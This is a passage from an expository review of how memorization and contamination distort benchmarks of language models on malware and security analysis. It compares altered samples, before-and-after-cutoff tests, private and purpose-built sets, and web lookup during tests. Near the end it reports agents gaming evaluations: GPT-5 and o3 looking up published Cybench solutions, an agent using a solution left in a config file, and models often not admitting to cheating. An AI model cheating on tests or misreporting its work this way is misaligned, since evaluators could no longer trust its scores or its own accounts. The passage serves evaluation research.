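*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews a later experiment by Xie and colleagues, who found that models depend strongly on evidence presented coherently. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time when Longpre and colleagues simply substituted one name for another in a passage, but followed the text 96% of the time when Xie and colleagues supplied fluent passages supporting the new answer. Changing one number in decompiled code is closer to Longpre and colleagues' substitution, but both experiments used older models and ordinary prose, so neither figure predicts the result for malware.

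A more recent experiment found little direct recall. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones, keeping totals and the order of events consistent. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower. Yet when the models got an altered question wrong, they gave the original answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, so familiar material had helped them in some way other than by supplying the answer.

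That low rate may not carry over to a test that changes only one detail. Tighidet and colleagues replaced every name, which also removed the cues that could trigger a memory, whereas an altered Graywick sample still contains "copper lantern nine". When they replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half had changed and then partly recovered, which suggests that mixing real and invented facts itself lowers accuracy.

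The closest test on code did find recall. Le and colleagues changed the inputs to LiveCodeBench programs so that the correct outputs also changed, then counted how often models still returned the old published output. GPT-4o did so for 13 programs and Llama 4 Maverick for nine, out of at most 96. Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3 showed little or no sign of recall. When the code contained misleading names, the counts fell to two for GPT-4o and three for Llama. Returning the old output is good evidence of memory, and the decline after renaming suggests that the original names helped trigger it.

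A model that reports the value in the text may have copied the number without analyzing the code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Guzmán Lorenzo planted wrong names and shortened constants in obfuscated JavaScript and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make the code readable. The model kept 6.283 where the exact value of 2π was intended, and added a comment identifying it as approximately 2π. In 15 of 17 runs that Guzmán Lorenzo examined by hand, it also kept wrong names in the code while describing the operations correctly in its comments. A tester can make copying less useful by choosing a value that the program calculates. If the altered code multiplies 17 by 60,000 to get the pause, the model has to follow the calculation to report the pause's length.

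The altered detail should appear in the write-up, be hard to guess, and have no influence on the other behavior the questions cover. The tester has to change it throughout the input, including any sandbox report, and must withhold the original file and web access. A second altered copy with a different value, such as 23 minutes, provides another check. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses such pairs to test whether a model has absorbed a particular document. If the model answers 17 for one copy and 23 for the other, its answer follows the text. If it answers ten for both, the code had no effect on that answer, and the undescribed samples show how often a guess would produce the same result.

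## Comparing samples from before and after the training cutoff

A tester can use samples that appeared after a model's training data ended, instead of editing samples the model may have memorized. If the model scores higher on older samples than on newer ones, memorization may explain the difference. The comparison doesn't require access to the training data or token probabilities, so it also works on commercial models. But old and new malware can differ in many other ways, as Chawla and Prasad's two collections did.

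### Trident's test on malware from 2026

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write detection rules. They gave the model a sandbox report on one malicious file and asked which behaviors distinguished it from harmless software. The model then turned each behavior into a short filter that can search other reports. The researchers had removed verdicts, tags and ATT&CK techniques from the reports, so Gemini had to work from the recorded behavior.

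Saul and colleagues ran their main test on BODMAS, a public dataset of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020. Gemini wrote 13,998 rules from the 4,307 malicious samples in the first month. The researchers discarded every rule that missed its own sample or flagged any of 7,006 harmless files, and applied a few other checks, which left 8,648 rules. Over the following 12 months of data, these rules caught 94.2% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless files.

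BODMAS had been public for years by January 2025, the stated training cutoff for Gemini 3. To check for leakage, Saul and colleagues repeated the experiment with malware first seen in 2026. They chose hashes from MalwareBazaar by drawing from each of 520 families in turn, and got the sandbox reports from VirusTotal. They again used 4,307 samples to write the rules, which left 589 for the test. The new rules caught 93.9% of the test samples. Because this is so close to the rate on BODMAS, they conclude that leakage doesn't explain the success of their rules.

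With 589 samples, the 95% margin of error on the new rate is

1.96 × √(0.939 × 0.061 / 589) ≈ 0.019,

or about 1.9 percentage points either way. The margin on the older rate is only about 0.2 points, because that test had more than 45,000 malicious samples. The older rate is therefore higher by 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.6 to 2.3. If the two tests were otherwise alike, memory could have added about two points to the BODMAS result, but probably not ten. The true interval is somewhat wider, because rules tend to catch or miss samples from the same family together.

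### Other differences between the two tests

The researchers filtered the 2026 rules with the same old harmless files as before. They didn't collect new ones, since MalwareBazaar hosts only malware and copyright often prevents people from sharing ordinary programs. If a background service introduced in 2023 left traces in every recent sandbox report, a rule that matched those traces would catch all the new malware and still pass the filter, because the old harmless files lack them. Gemini would first have to mistake the traces for malicious behavior, but it does make such mistakes. When it judged 500 harmless BODMAS files directly, it called 8.8% of them malicious. The 93.9% may therefore include detections by rules that would also flag ordinary software from 2026, and the experiment didn't measure a false alarm rate for that year.

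The two tests also divided their samples differently. The BODMAS test applied rules from one month to malware from later months. The 2026 samples came from a single pool, and Saul and colleagues don't mention dividing it by date. The pool had about nine samples per family, so if they divided it at random, most test samples came from the same families as samples used to write the rules.

The size of this advantage can be estimated from the BODMAS results, because Saul and colleagues report misses separately for families that did and did not occur in the first month. In the version of the system where Gemini judges the uncertain cases, leaving out the unfamiliar families would have raised the average detection rate by only about half a percentage point. Drawing evenly from 520 families probably had the opposite effect, since it gives rare malware more weight than an ordinary stream of files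 would.

Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during the experiment, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the 2026 rules. Both versions have the same stated cutoff, but if the newer one writes better rules, that improvement could have hidden a drop in performance from losing the benefit of memorized training data.

Many of the 520 families probably also predate the cutoff. Gemini couldn't have trained on a file created in 2026, but its training data could have included descriptions of earlier samples from the same family. The experiment therefore tests for memorization of particular samples much better than for memorization of families.

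Memorizing particular samples was unlikely to affect the result. Gemini wrote the rules, but an ordinary program applied them and Gemini was never given the test samples, so having memorized that a certain BODMAS file was malicious wouldn't have helped catch it. Memory could help only indirectly, for example if its training data described later versions of a family and Gemini wrote a rule broad enough to cover them. Most of the missed samples also had nearly empty reports, because the malware had detected the sandbox or crashed. No rule can match behavior that the sandbox didn't record, even a rule based on memory.

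Gemini's direct verdicts are more exposed to contamination than the rules are. When Gemini read the reports itself, it identified 96.2% of 500 malicious BODMAS samples. The complete Trident system, which caught 96.4% of the malware, combines the rules with a conventional classifier and uses Gemini's verdict when the two disagree. Saul and colleagues didn't repeat either test on the 2026 samples. Their conclusion is plausible, but it covers only the rules.

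### PentestEval's before-and-after table

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used the same design for penetration testing, in which authorized testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It tested nine models on 12 purpose-built systems and, for each model, separated tasks involving vulnerabilities disclosed before that model's cutoff from all other tasks. The table shows the results averaged over the nine models, on a scale where 1 is best. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

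| Stage | Disclosed before the cutoff | Disclosed later or never | Difference | Models that did better on the older group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding possible weaknesses | 0.37 | 0.17 | +0.20 | 9 of 9 |
| Discarding those that don't apply | 0.58 | 0.49 | +0.09 | 7 of 9 |
| Choosing what to try next | 0.45 | 0.31 | +0.14 | 7 of 9 |
| Writing a working exploit | 0.04 | 0.53 | −0.49 | 0 of 9 |
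| Repairing a failed exploit | 0.51 | 0.72 | −0.21 | 1 of 9 |

Yang and colleagues see no consistent advantage for the older vulnerabilities and conclude that exposure to public information had a limited effect. The results are inconsistent across the five stages, but at two of them the difference between older and newer vulnerabilities is in the same direction for all nine models.

Web searches could explain the advantage in finding weaknesses, even without memorized training data. At that stage, the models planned the searches and a program carried them out. A vulnerability is easier to find this way if it has an entry in a public database.

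The groups differ in this respect because the later group includes 83 weaknesses that have no entry in CVE, the standard public catalog. It also includes vulnerabilities disclosed after each model's cutoff, which number 136 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model with the earliest cutoff, but only 13 for Claude 3.7. For the more recent models, the table therefore mostly compares cataloged weaknesses with uncataloged ones.

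The large difference in success rates for writing exploits is further evidence that the groups aren't comparable. Remembering a vulnerability is unlikely to lower a model's success rate from 53% to 4%, so the older group must contain much harder tasks. That difference in difficulty could easily hide a moderate benefit from memory. Removing the 83 uncataloged weaknesses would make the comparison cleaner, but 13 vulnerabilities are too few for a useful result on Claude 3.7.

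### Training data from after the stated cutoff

A tester who relies on the wrong cutoff can misclassify samples. Anthropic gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025 but a training data cutoff of July 2025, so a tester who used the earlier date would count six months of possible training data as new. For three models in Anthropic's *models overview*, the gap between the two dates ranges from zero to five months.

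Training also continues after pretraining. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a stated cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, while user preferences collected later reveal a little about subsequent events. Anthropic notes that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback and bug reports. An analyst's feedback on a conversation about a new sample could in principle enter the training data this way before anyone publishes a write-up.

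A model's denial that it knows of an event doesn't settle whether the event was in its training data, because the denial can depend on what its instructions say about its cutoff. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when the US and Chinese presidents had met in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When the instructions gave its cutoff as November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may not be knowledge from after the stated cutoff, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed.

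Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. *ScienceMeter* (2025), which tests models on scientific papers, leaves out roughly three months on each side of the cutoff. The model's release date is a stricter limit, since the developer can't have trained the released version on anything later, although instructions the developer adds to the model's input can still contain newer facts.

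### Effective cutoffs

A model may also know little about the last months or years before its stated cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. It scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used a statistical method to find the dates at which the average score dropped.

xAI's Grok-4 scored lower on events after around the end of 2024, close to its stated cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 for events before February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and to 0.05 for later events. The second drop matches the stated cutoff of January 2025, but the model also scored lower on events from the nearly two years before that drop than on earlier ones. GPT-OSS-120B's scores dropped only once, for events from September 2023 onward, ten months before the July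 2024 cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues attribute to OpenAI.

Some of these declines may reflect caution rather than missing knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 29% of the questions in the earliest period and 47% in the middle one. A refusal scores zero even if the model has some memory of the event.

The gap for GPT-OSS-120B affects the PentestEval comparison, which uses a cutoff of June 2024 for that model. The benchmark contains 24 vulnerabilities disclosed between October 2023 and June 2024. Yang and colleagues count them as older vulnerabilities that may have been in GPT-OSS-120B's training data, but the measurement in *LLMLagBench* suggests that the model may have learned almost nothing about that period.

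Old text in new web crawls can have a similar effect. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's versions each model predicted best. The training data for the RedPajama models included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model they tested best matched versions from mid-2019.

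A search of the training data explained the difference. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023, because web crawls had picked up older copies and deduplication had missed many that differed slightly. Models trained on the Pile did match its Wikipedia copy from March 2020, which the Pile's developers had included three times. A source's stated date was therefore accurate only when the version from that date outnumbered the older ones.

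Malware catalogs change in the same way. If a catalog corrected its entry on Graywick, the invented password stealer, in 2025, a model with a 2026 cutoff could still give the 2024 details.

A before-and-after difference looks smaller if the training data includes samples from after the stated cutoff, or few from just before it. In the first case, the model may have memorized some samples that the tester counts as new. In the second, it has memorized few of the most recent samples that the tester counts as old. Leaving out samples dated close to the cutoff, on either side, reduces both errors. Trident's samples are well separated from the cutoff, because BODMAS ends more than four years before Gemini's stated cutoff and the new samples begin almost a year after it. Some of the new samples may still have appeared before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they might not all meet the stricter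 release-date standard.

### Which date matters

A sample has several dates, and the most convenient ones are poor evidence for or against contamination. The build timestamp in a Windows program should show when it was compiled, but malware authors can change it to any date, and some compilers write the same fixed date into every program.

The first-seen date is more reliable, because the file must have existed when a public service received it. But the file may have been in use for months before then, or it may have been submitted before its first attack. Saul and colleagues cite earlier research that found malware developers often submit early versions to services such as VirusTotal and change the code until no scanner detects it. The finished version then gets a later first-seen date than a nearly identical draft.

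For contamination, the important date is when the answer to the test question became public. This date depends on the question:

| Question | Date that should fall after the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Which server does this file contact? | First public report on this file, or on another that uses the same server |
| What is the family called, and what does it do? | First write-up of the family under any name |
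| What were the original function names? | First leak of the source code, or publication of any code it copies |
| Is the file malicious? | First description of the behavior that gives it away |

For example, a Mirai variant built in 2026 may use a server address that no earlier report mentions, but its function names may have been public since the leak in 2016. That sample is new for the first question in the table but old for the third.

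Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026), in *BioStudyBench*, had a similar problem with biomedical studies, whose results often appear online before a journal publishes them. They dated each study by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, online or in print, which excluded 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. A malware tester could select samples in a similar way:

1. Start from the model's training data cutoff and add a few months, or use the release date. For several models, use the latest date or decide separately for each model and sample. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting, removes a question only for those models whose cutoff came after the question opened.
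2. Look up each sample's first-seen date on several services and keep the earliest.
3. Search for the hash, the family's names and any distinctive strings. Record the earliest page that answers the test question, including automatic sandbox reports.
4. Compare the functions with older samples and leaked source, ignoring names, and record how much of the code is old.
5. Take the older samples from the same service, with a similar mix of file types and families, and from well before the cutoff. Collect harmless files from both periods.
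6. Run a closed-book test, and mark the questions that the model can already answer.

This procedure may leave few samples. Li and colleagues started with 404,019 records from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and used classifiers to narrow them to 2,131 suitable studies. They then showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol only the research questions and gave lower priority to findings it could predict. After further checks, 25 tasks remained.

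The last step of the procedure is necessary even when all the dates are correct. GPT-6 Sol reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings in the 2,131 studies, yet it predicted the direction and significance of 83% of the findings that showed an effect. In the final benchmark, eight models passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks without any data. Every study was newer than the models' stated cutoffs, so the most likely explanation is prior knowledge of how such studies usually turn out.

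### New samples, families and techniques

Malware can be new in different ways. A new sample may be another build of a known family, such as a Graywick file with different servers. A new family has its own code and name but may steal passwords in a familiar way. A new technique is a method that nobody has publicly described. A model could have learned less from write-ups about a new family than about a new sample, and least about a new technique.

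Saul and colleagues' results show that malware from new families is harder to detect. On a simple average over the 12 BODMAS test months, the rules backed up by Gemini missed 5.3% of samples from families that occurred in the first month and 13.9% of samples from other families. A decision-tree classifier trained on file features missed 6.0% and 24.4%, respectively.

These differences don't measure what Gemini learned about the families in pretraining. The "new" families were missing only from the samples used to write the rules, and all of them appeared years before Gemini's cutoff. The difference was also larger for the classifier, which wasn't trained on any write-ups, than for Gemini's rules. Testing whether Gemini had memorized families would require families that nobody had described before the cutoff.

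An old malware family can look new if it appears under a different name. In one of Saul and colleagues' examples, rules from older families, including "darkkomet", caught a sample of "fynloski", a family that first appeared in BODMAS four months after the training month. But the ATT&CK catalog lists Fynloski and DarkKomet as two names for the same remote-access tool, DarkComet. The sample was probably older malware under another vendor's label, which would partly explain why it shared behavior with older malware. Some of the 520 names in the 2026 collection could be duplicates of this kind.

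Samples that use new techniques are the hardest to collect. Saul and colleagues argue that malicious techniques change more slowly than the files that use them, which would explain why their rules kept working for a year. If so, a test of recent samples will contain few new techniques, and its overall score will be a poor measure of how well a model handles them. None of the malware trials described earlier includes a separate score for techniques that were undocumented at the model's cutoff.

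### Whether memory is expertise

Remembering known malware is arguably a real skill that shouldn't count as contamination. Experienced analysts also recognize families, which saves them hours of work. Much new malware reuses old code, so knowledge of old families remains useful. Removing everything familiar from a test would make it less like an analyst's actual work. *DIRE* defends its shared library functions on similar grounds.

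Background knowledge can also prevent errors. Saul and colleagues describe a dataset in which the word "Spotify" occurred in 3% of the samples, all of them malicious. A conventional classifier could learn to treat the word as a sign of malware, but Saul and colleagues expect a language model to avoid this mistake because it has learned that Spotify is a music service.

Whether the objection holds depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a company wants to know how many of next month's files a tool will catch, knowledge of malware families is part of the tool's value. The test should then contain known and unknown families in the proportions the company expects. The tool still shouldn't get credit for remembering an individual file's verdict, unless that file is likely to appear again.

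If a test is meant to show that a model can work out what unfamiliar code does, memory of the malware family is contamination. A high score on Graywick builds doesn't show that ability when the write-up on Graywick contains the answers. It also doesn't show that the model could replace an analyst when a new family appears and the company has no write-up to consult.

Even for everyday detection, the value of remembering malware families changes over time. In BODMAS, the share of malware from families that were absent in the first month was 3.4% in October 2019, reached 23.2% in July 2020 and was 15.1% in the last month. At the average miss rates above, an increase from 3.4% to 23.2% would raise the overall miss rate from 5.6% to 7.3%. The effect would be larger for a system that relied more on recognizing families.

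Good analysts also check what they remember against the code. A model that reports Graywick's published ten-minute pause when the code shows thirty minutes has recalled the write-up without checking it. A test of expertise can allow recognition and still include questions about details that have changed since the write-up.

### Using an older model to correct for difficulty

If a model does worse on new malware, the new samples may be harder. A tester can estimate the difference in difficulty with an older model whose cutoff came before both groups of samples. Since its training data includes no samples from either group, a drop in its score on the newer group should mainly reflect difficulty.

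The table uses invented results. The newer model may have trained on write-ups of the 2023 samples but not of the 2026 ones.

| Model | Training cutoff | Samples from 2023 | Samples from 2026 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | June 2025 | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Older | June 2022 | 50% | 42% | 8 points |

Subtracting the older model's drop from the newer model's gives the estimate:

(70 − 55) − (50 − 42) = 7 points.

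Without the correction, the tester might have attributed all 15 points to memory. Economists use the same method, called difference in differences, to separate the effect of a policy from a general trend.

The result assumes that harder samples lower both models' scores by the same number of points. They might instead lower both scores by the same proportion. The older model kept 84% of its score, so the newer one would have fallen from 70% to about 59% from difficulty alone, leaving only 4 points of its drop to attribute to memory. If the odds of a correct answer fell by the same factor for both models, the newer one would have fallen to about 63%, leaving 8 points. The data can't determine which assumption is right, so a tester should report the range.

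The estimate also needs many samples, because it combines the errors of four scores. With 600 samples from each period and independent errors, the margin of error is about 8 points, so an estimate of 7 could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 4,000 samples per period, or fewer if both models tend to fail on the same samples.

What the models learned about malware families in training can distort the correction. The older model may have learned about families described before June 2022. If these are less common in the 2026 samples, some of its 8-point drop comes from losing that advantage, and subtracting the whole drop makes the estimate too low. The newer model may also have learned about many of the families in the 2026 samples, and the calculation doesn't account for that advantage. Using only 2023 samples from families first described after June 2022, and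 2026 samples from families first described after June 2025, would reduce both problems.

The older model must also be good enough for its score to fall, because a model that gets almost everything wrong in both periods provides no information about difficulty. The correction can't be used for BODMAS because Saul and colleagues found no sufficiently powerful reasoning model with a cutoff before the dataset's publication. For later malware, a tester could keep a copy of an open-weight model to use as the older one, since a commercial model may become unavailable, as Gemini 3 Pro did during the Trident experiment.

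## Unpublished and purpose-built test samples

Recent samples protect a test only until a newer model trains on write-ups of them. Samples whose answers have never been public can protect it for longer. A tester can take them from a company's own files or write new ones. But private samples may be harder or easier than public ones, and other researchers can't inspect them.

### Security flaws in a private codebase

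The most direct comparison of public and private code concerns security flaws in source code, not malware. In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues (2025) tested five models on two sets of flaws. The public set has 100 flaws from CWE-Bench-Java, each from a different open-source project and each with a CVE entry and a published fix. The private set, TS-Vuls, has 35 flaws from Teamscale, a commercial code-analysis tool with more than 1.7 million lines of code. Teamscale's developer, CQSE, had fixed these flaws without publishing them.

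For each flaw, the model received the unfixed version of every file that the real fix had changed. It had to list any problems and the methods (Java's functions) involved in each. The flaw counted as found if at least one listed problem involved a method that the fix had changed. Each problem that involved none of those methods counted as a false alarm.

The table gives the F1 scores. The last two columns divide the public set by the year of the CVE entry.

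| Model | Stated cutoff | Public set (100) | TS-Vuls (35) | Public, before 2023 (81) | Public, 2023 onward (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
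| Average | | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

All five models did worse on the private code. The average detection rate fell from 67% to 45%, and precision, the share of reported problems that were real, fell from 56% to 34%. The drop in precision was statistically significant for every model except Gemini.

The split by date gave a smaller average drop of 13 points. The drop in F1 score was significant only for o3-mini, though GPT-4o's detection rate also fell significantly. Dozono and colleagues call this result inconclusive. The split is also a weak test of contamination, because only one of the 19 newer flaws has a CVE entry from 2024. The rest are presumably from 2023, and all five models have cutoffs in October 2023 or later, so most of the "new" flaws could have been in the training data. The flawed code may be even older, since a flaw can exist for years before anyone reports it.

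### How much of the gap is contamination

The 22-point gap could reflect contamination, a difference in difficulty, or both. A significant p-value shows that the models did worse on TS-Vuls, but it doesn't identify the cause.

The mix of flaws doesn't explain the gap in detection rates. About 71% of the private flaws involve access control, such as a file path that leads outside a permitted folder, compared with 46% of the public ones. The rest in both sets are injection flaws, which let an attacker's input run as code. On the public set, the models found an average of 72% of access-control flaws and 63% of injection flaws. If the public set had the same mix as TS-Vuls, the average detection rate on it would be about 70% instead of 67%, and the gap would grow from 22 points to 24.

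Other differences between the two sets could matter more. TS-Vuls comes from a single product, whose flaws may be unusually complex or depend on files that the models didn't receive. Longer files also give a model more opportunities for false alarms, and a model is more likely to pick a changed method by chance when a fix changes many methods. Dozono and colleagues don't report how the two sets compare in file length or in the number of methods changed per fix.

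GPT-4o's results are also hard to explain by contamination alone. Its F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.45 on access-control flaws but rose slightly on injection flaws, from 0.63 to 0.67. That rise could be due to chance, because TS-Vuls has only ten injection flaws. Dozono and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Ahmed and colleagues, which compared code completion and summarization on open and closed code. Performance dropped significantly on closed C++ code but not on closed C# code.

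A conventional code analyzer would have been a useful control for difficulty, because it can't have memorized CVE entries. Without one, it's impossible to tell how many of the 22 points are due to difficulty and how many to memorization.

### Project Ire's hard targets

The closest published example for malware is in Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025). Project Ire is an agent that decompiles a file, summarizes its functions and classifies it as malicious or not. Microsoft first tested it on Windows drivers, taking the malicious ones from a public database of drivers that attackers use and the harmless ones from Windows Update. The agent detected 83% of the malicious drivers and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones.

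Microsoft then gave the agent nearly 4,000 files created after its language models' training cutoff. None of the company's other automated tools could classify these files, which were waiting for expert review. This time it detected 26% of the malware and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files. Of the files it flagged, 89% were malicious.

The drop from 83% to 26% is much larger than the drop on TS-Vuls, but it is even weaker evidence of memorization. The second set contains only files that other tools had failed on, so it was bound to be hard. The public set was also limited to drivers.

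The second result is more useful evidence of how the agent handles files it hasn't seen before. An agent that flagged files at random would flag malicious and harmless ones at the same rate, but Project Ire flagged malicious files at more than six times the rate of harmless ones. However, Microsoft doesn't name the models or give their training cutoffs, so outsiders can't check which of the malware families were already public when the models were trained.

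### Backdoors planted in known programs

A tester can also create a new answer by changing a program that is already public. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (2026), Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues describe BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the software company Quesma. They added backdoors (hidden code that gives an attacker access) to open-source network programs, including the web server lighttpd and the DNS server dnsmasq. Agents received the compiled programs and usually had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 49% of the tasks. On clean programs, models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time.

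A later results page from Quesma, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists 33 tasks and 26 models. One version of GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms.

Models could not have memorized where the backdoors were, but they could have memorized the rest of the program. That knowledge might help a model notice an added function, but a single case shows how it can also make a model less suspicious of a change. In dnsmasq, Opus 4.6 found the planted code that runs shell commands, then decided that it was probably the program's normal script feature without checking where the commands came from.

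In one published example, part of the answer was still readable. Claude Opus 4.5 found the lighttpd backdoor after tracing a suspicious system call to a function whose visible name mentioned a debug header, and it cited that name as a reason for suspicion. Grabowski and colleagues acknowledge that they made little effort to hide the backdoors and that a skilled analyst could find them fairly easily.

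### Programs written from scratch

Spence and colleagues used no public code in their benchmark, SRE-Bench. It has 19 new programs averaging about 16,900 lines, which they compiled in different ways to get 262 test files. Four programs imitate malware but are harmless because they write only inside a sandbox and never contact another machine. The agent has to write a cleanup tool that undoes six kinds of damage, such as encrypted files and a fake cryptocurrency miner, without harming the user's own data. File names and keys change on every run, so an agent can't reuse an answer from an earlier attempt.

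On these four programs, GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 5.72 out of 6, GPT-5.6 Sol 2.06, Claude Opus 5 0.34 and Claude Fable 5.1 0.19. Astra can't have remembered programs that had never been public, so its score is good evidence that a model can work out what unfamiliar code does. But the averages leave out runs that produced no gradable result, and Astra often refused for safety reasons. Across the whole benchmark, only 181 of its 262 runs were gradable. Low scores can also understate what a model understood, because a cleanup tool that handles only part of one kind of damage gets no points for that kind.

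Spence and colleagues also measured how much easier a task becomes when most of the code is public. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 three compression programs, each compiled in eight ways, and asked them to reverse the compression.

| Program | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-5.5 | Average cost per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90–1.60 |
| Public encoder with about 200 changed lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19–2.78 |
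| New, full size | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $24.37–31.45 |

The researchers conclude that models found the modified public program easy because they recognized it. But the full-size program is also more complex than the modified one, with six altered compression methods and its own error correction. A fairer comparison would use a public program of equal complexity. The experiment does show that changing 200 lines isn't enough to make a known program hard for models, and that novelty alone doesn't make code hard for them.

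The main drawback is the amount of expert work required. SRE-Bench took more than 5,000 hours, or over 260 hours per program, including the grading systems. Even so, its four malware programs appear to be versions of one design in four programming languages, so they provide much less variety than four separate designs would.

Other purpose-built sets take less work to make because their programs are short. The 12 programs in CrackMeBench average 36 lines. Some sets are also only partly original. Spence and colleagues say that 39 of the 48 programs behind CREBench, the set of encryption puzzles, are slight modifications of open-source code.

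### Three sources of private samples

Files collected during incident response, the investigation of a real attack, would be the most realistic test samples. Project Ire's hard targets are the nearest published equivalent. The table compares incident-response files with the two kinds of purpose-built sample.

| Source | What stays secret | What it loses in realism | What limits the number |
|---|---|---|---|
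| Incident-response files | The file and its analysis, unless another victim uploads a copy; the family may be well known | Little, though unusually serious attacks may be overrepresented | Victims have to agree, and experts have to establish every answer |
| New harmless programs | Everything, as long as nobody leaks them | Their authors aren't criminals, and safety rules out some behavior | Over 260 hours per program in SRE-Bench |
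| Known programs with planted changes | Only the change | The program is real, but the change may be simpler than a real attack | Writing and checking each change; BinaryAudit has 33 tasks in all |

New programs are best for testing pure analysis, while incident files are better for predicting how a tool will perform on a company's own network. Planting changes in a familiar program takes little work and tests whether a model notices them.

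### Looking up the answer during a test

A model that has never trained on a sample can still find its write-up if it has web access. Computing a file's hash takes one command, and searching for the hash may lead to a sandbox report or a blog post with the answers. The model doesn't always need the file to get the hash. In *CyberSOCEval*, Deason and colleagues print an example report that lists the sample's hash and file name at the top. For Graywick, a search for "copper lantern nine" would be enough to find the write-up.

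Choosing samples from after the training cutoff doesn't prevent this, because the agent searches the web as it is on the day of the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues measured the problem in three of Perplexity's search agents in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, for about 3.4% of the questions. Across the tests in the study, blocking that site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by roughly 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the total score for Humanity's Last Exam is about half a point. The real effect could be larger, because the study counted only copies on Hugging Face whose web addresses were recognizable.

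The rate depends heavily on how widely a test has spread. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* tested a different agent on six medical tests. The agent found explicit answers online for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test that many exam-preparation sites have copied, but for only about 1% in MedXpertQA. On MedMCQA, it was right 97.5% of the time when it retrieved the answer and 84.4% of the time when its searches turned up only web addresses related to the test. The study estimates the overall inflation of scores at up to 4%.

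Security tests have the same problem. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed logs from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges taken from past competitions. It identified three cases where GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding a published solution, and one where o3 did. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough and searched it for text in the format of the answer.

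None of these studies tested malware analysis, where lookup could be easier because a hash identifies one exact file. An agent with a medical question has to find a page that contains the question's wording.

### Network limits, log review and neutral names

Cutting off web access is the most reliable control, but some tasks need the web. CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software. It now runs coding tests offline and lets agents in security tests install packages and visit a short list of approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. An approved list is safer than a list of blocked sites because a tester can't know every place where a write-up has been reposted. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, scores fell much less than when they turned off search completely. Some of the remaining benefit of search could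 come from copies on other sites, although much of it probably comes from legitimate research.

A tester who has to allow wider access can review the logs for searches that led to an answer. CAISI has several language models read each log, then has people check what the models flag. The reviewing models became more accurate when CAISI told them the intended solution and gave them examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. Asking the tested model whether it cheated can't replace this review, because *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models often don't admit to cheating when asked. It also lists internet searches for solutions as a common form of cheating in AISI's security tests.

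Testers can make a sample harder to look up by giving files neutral names and deleting hashes, family names and antivirus labels from reports. An agent that has the original file can still compute its hash, so providing only the decompiled text gives more protection. Distinctive strings in that text remain searchable, but removing them could also make the analysis harder.

The test environment can also contain the answer. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file left in the environment. Spence and colleagues guard against such leaks by automatically rejecting any build in which a hidden behavior's name is still readable.

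### How a private set wears out

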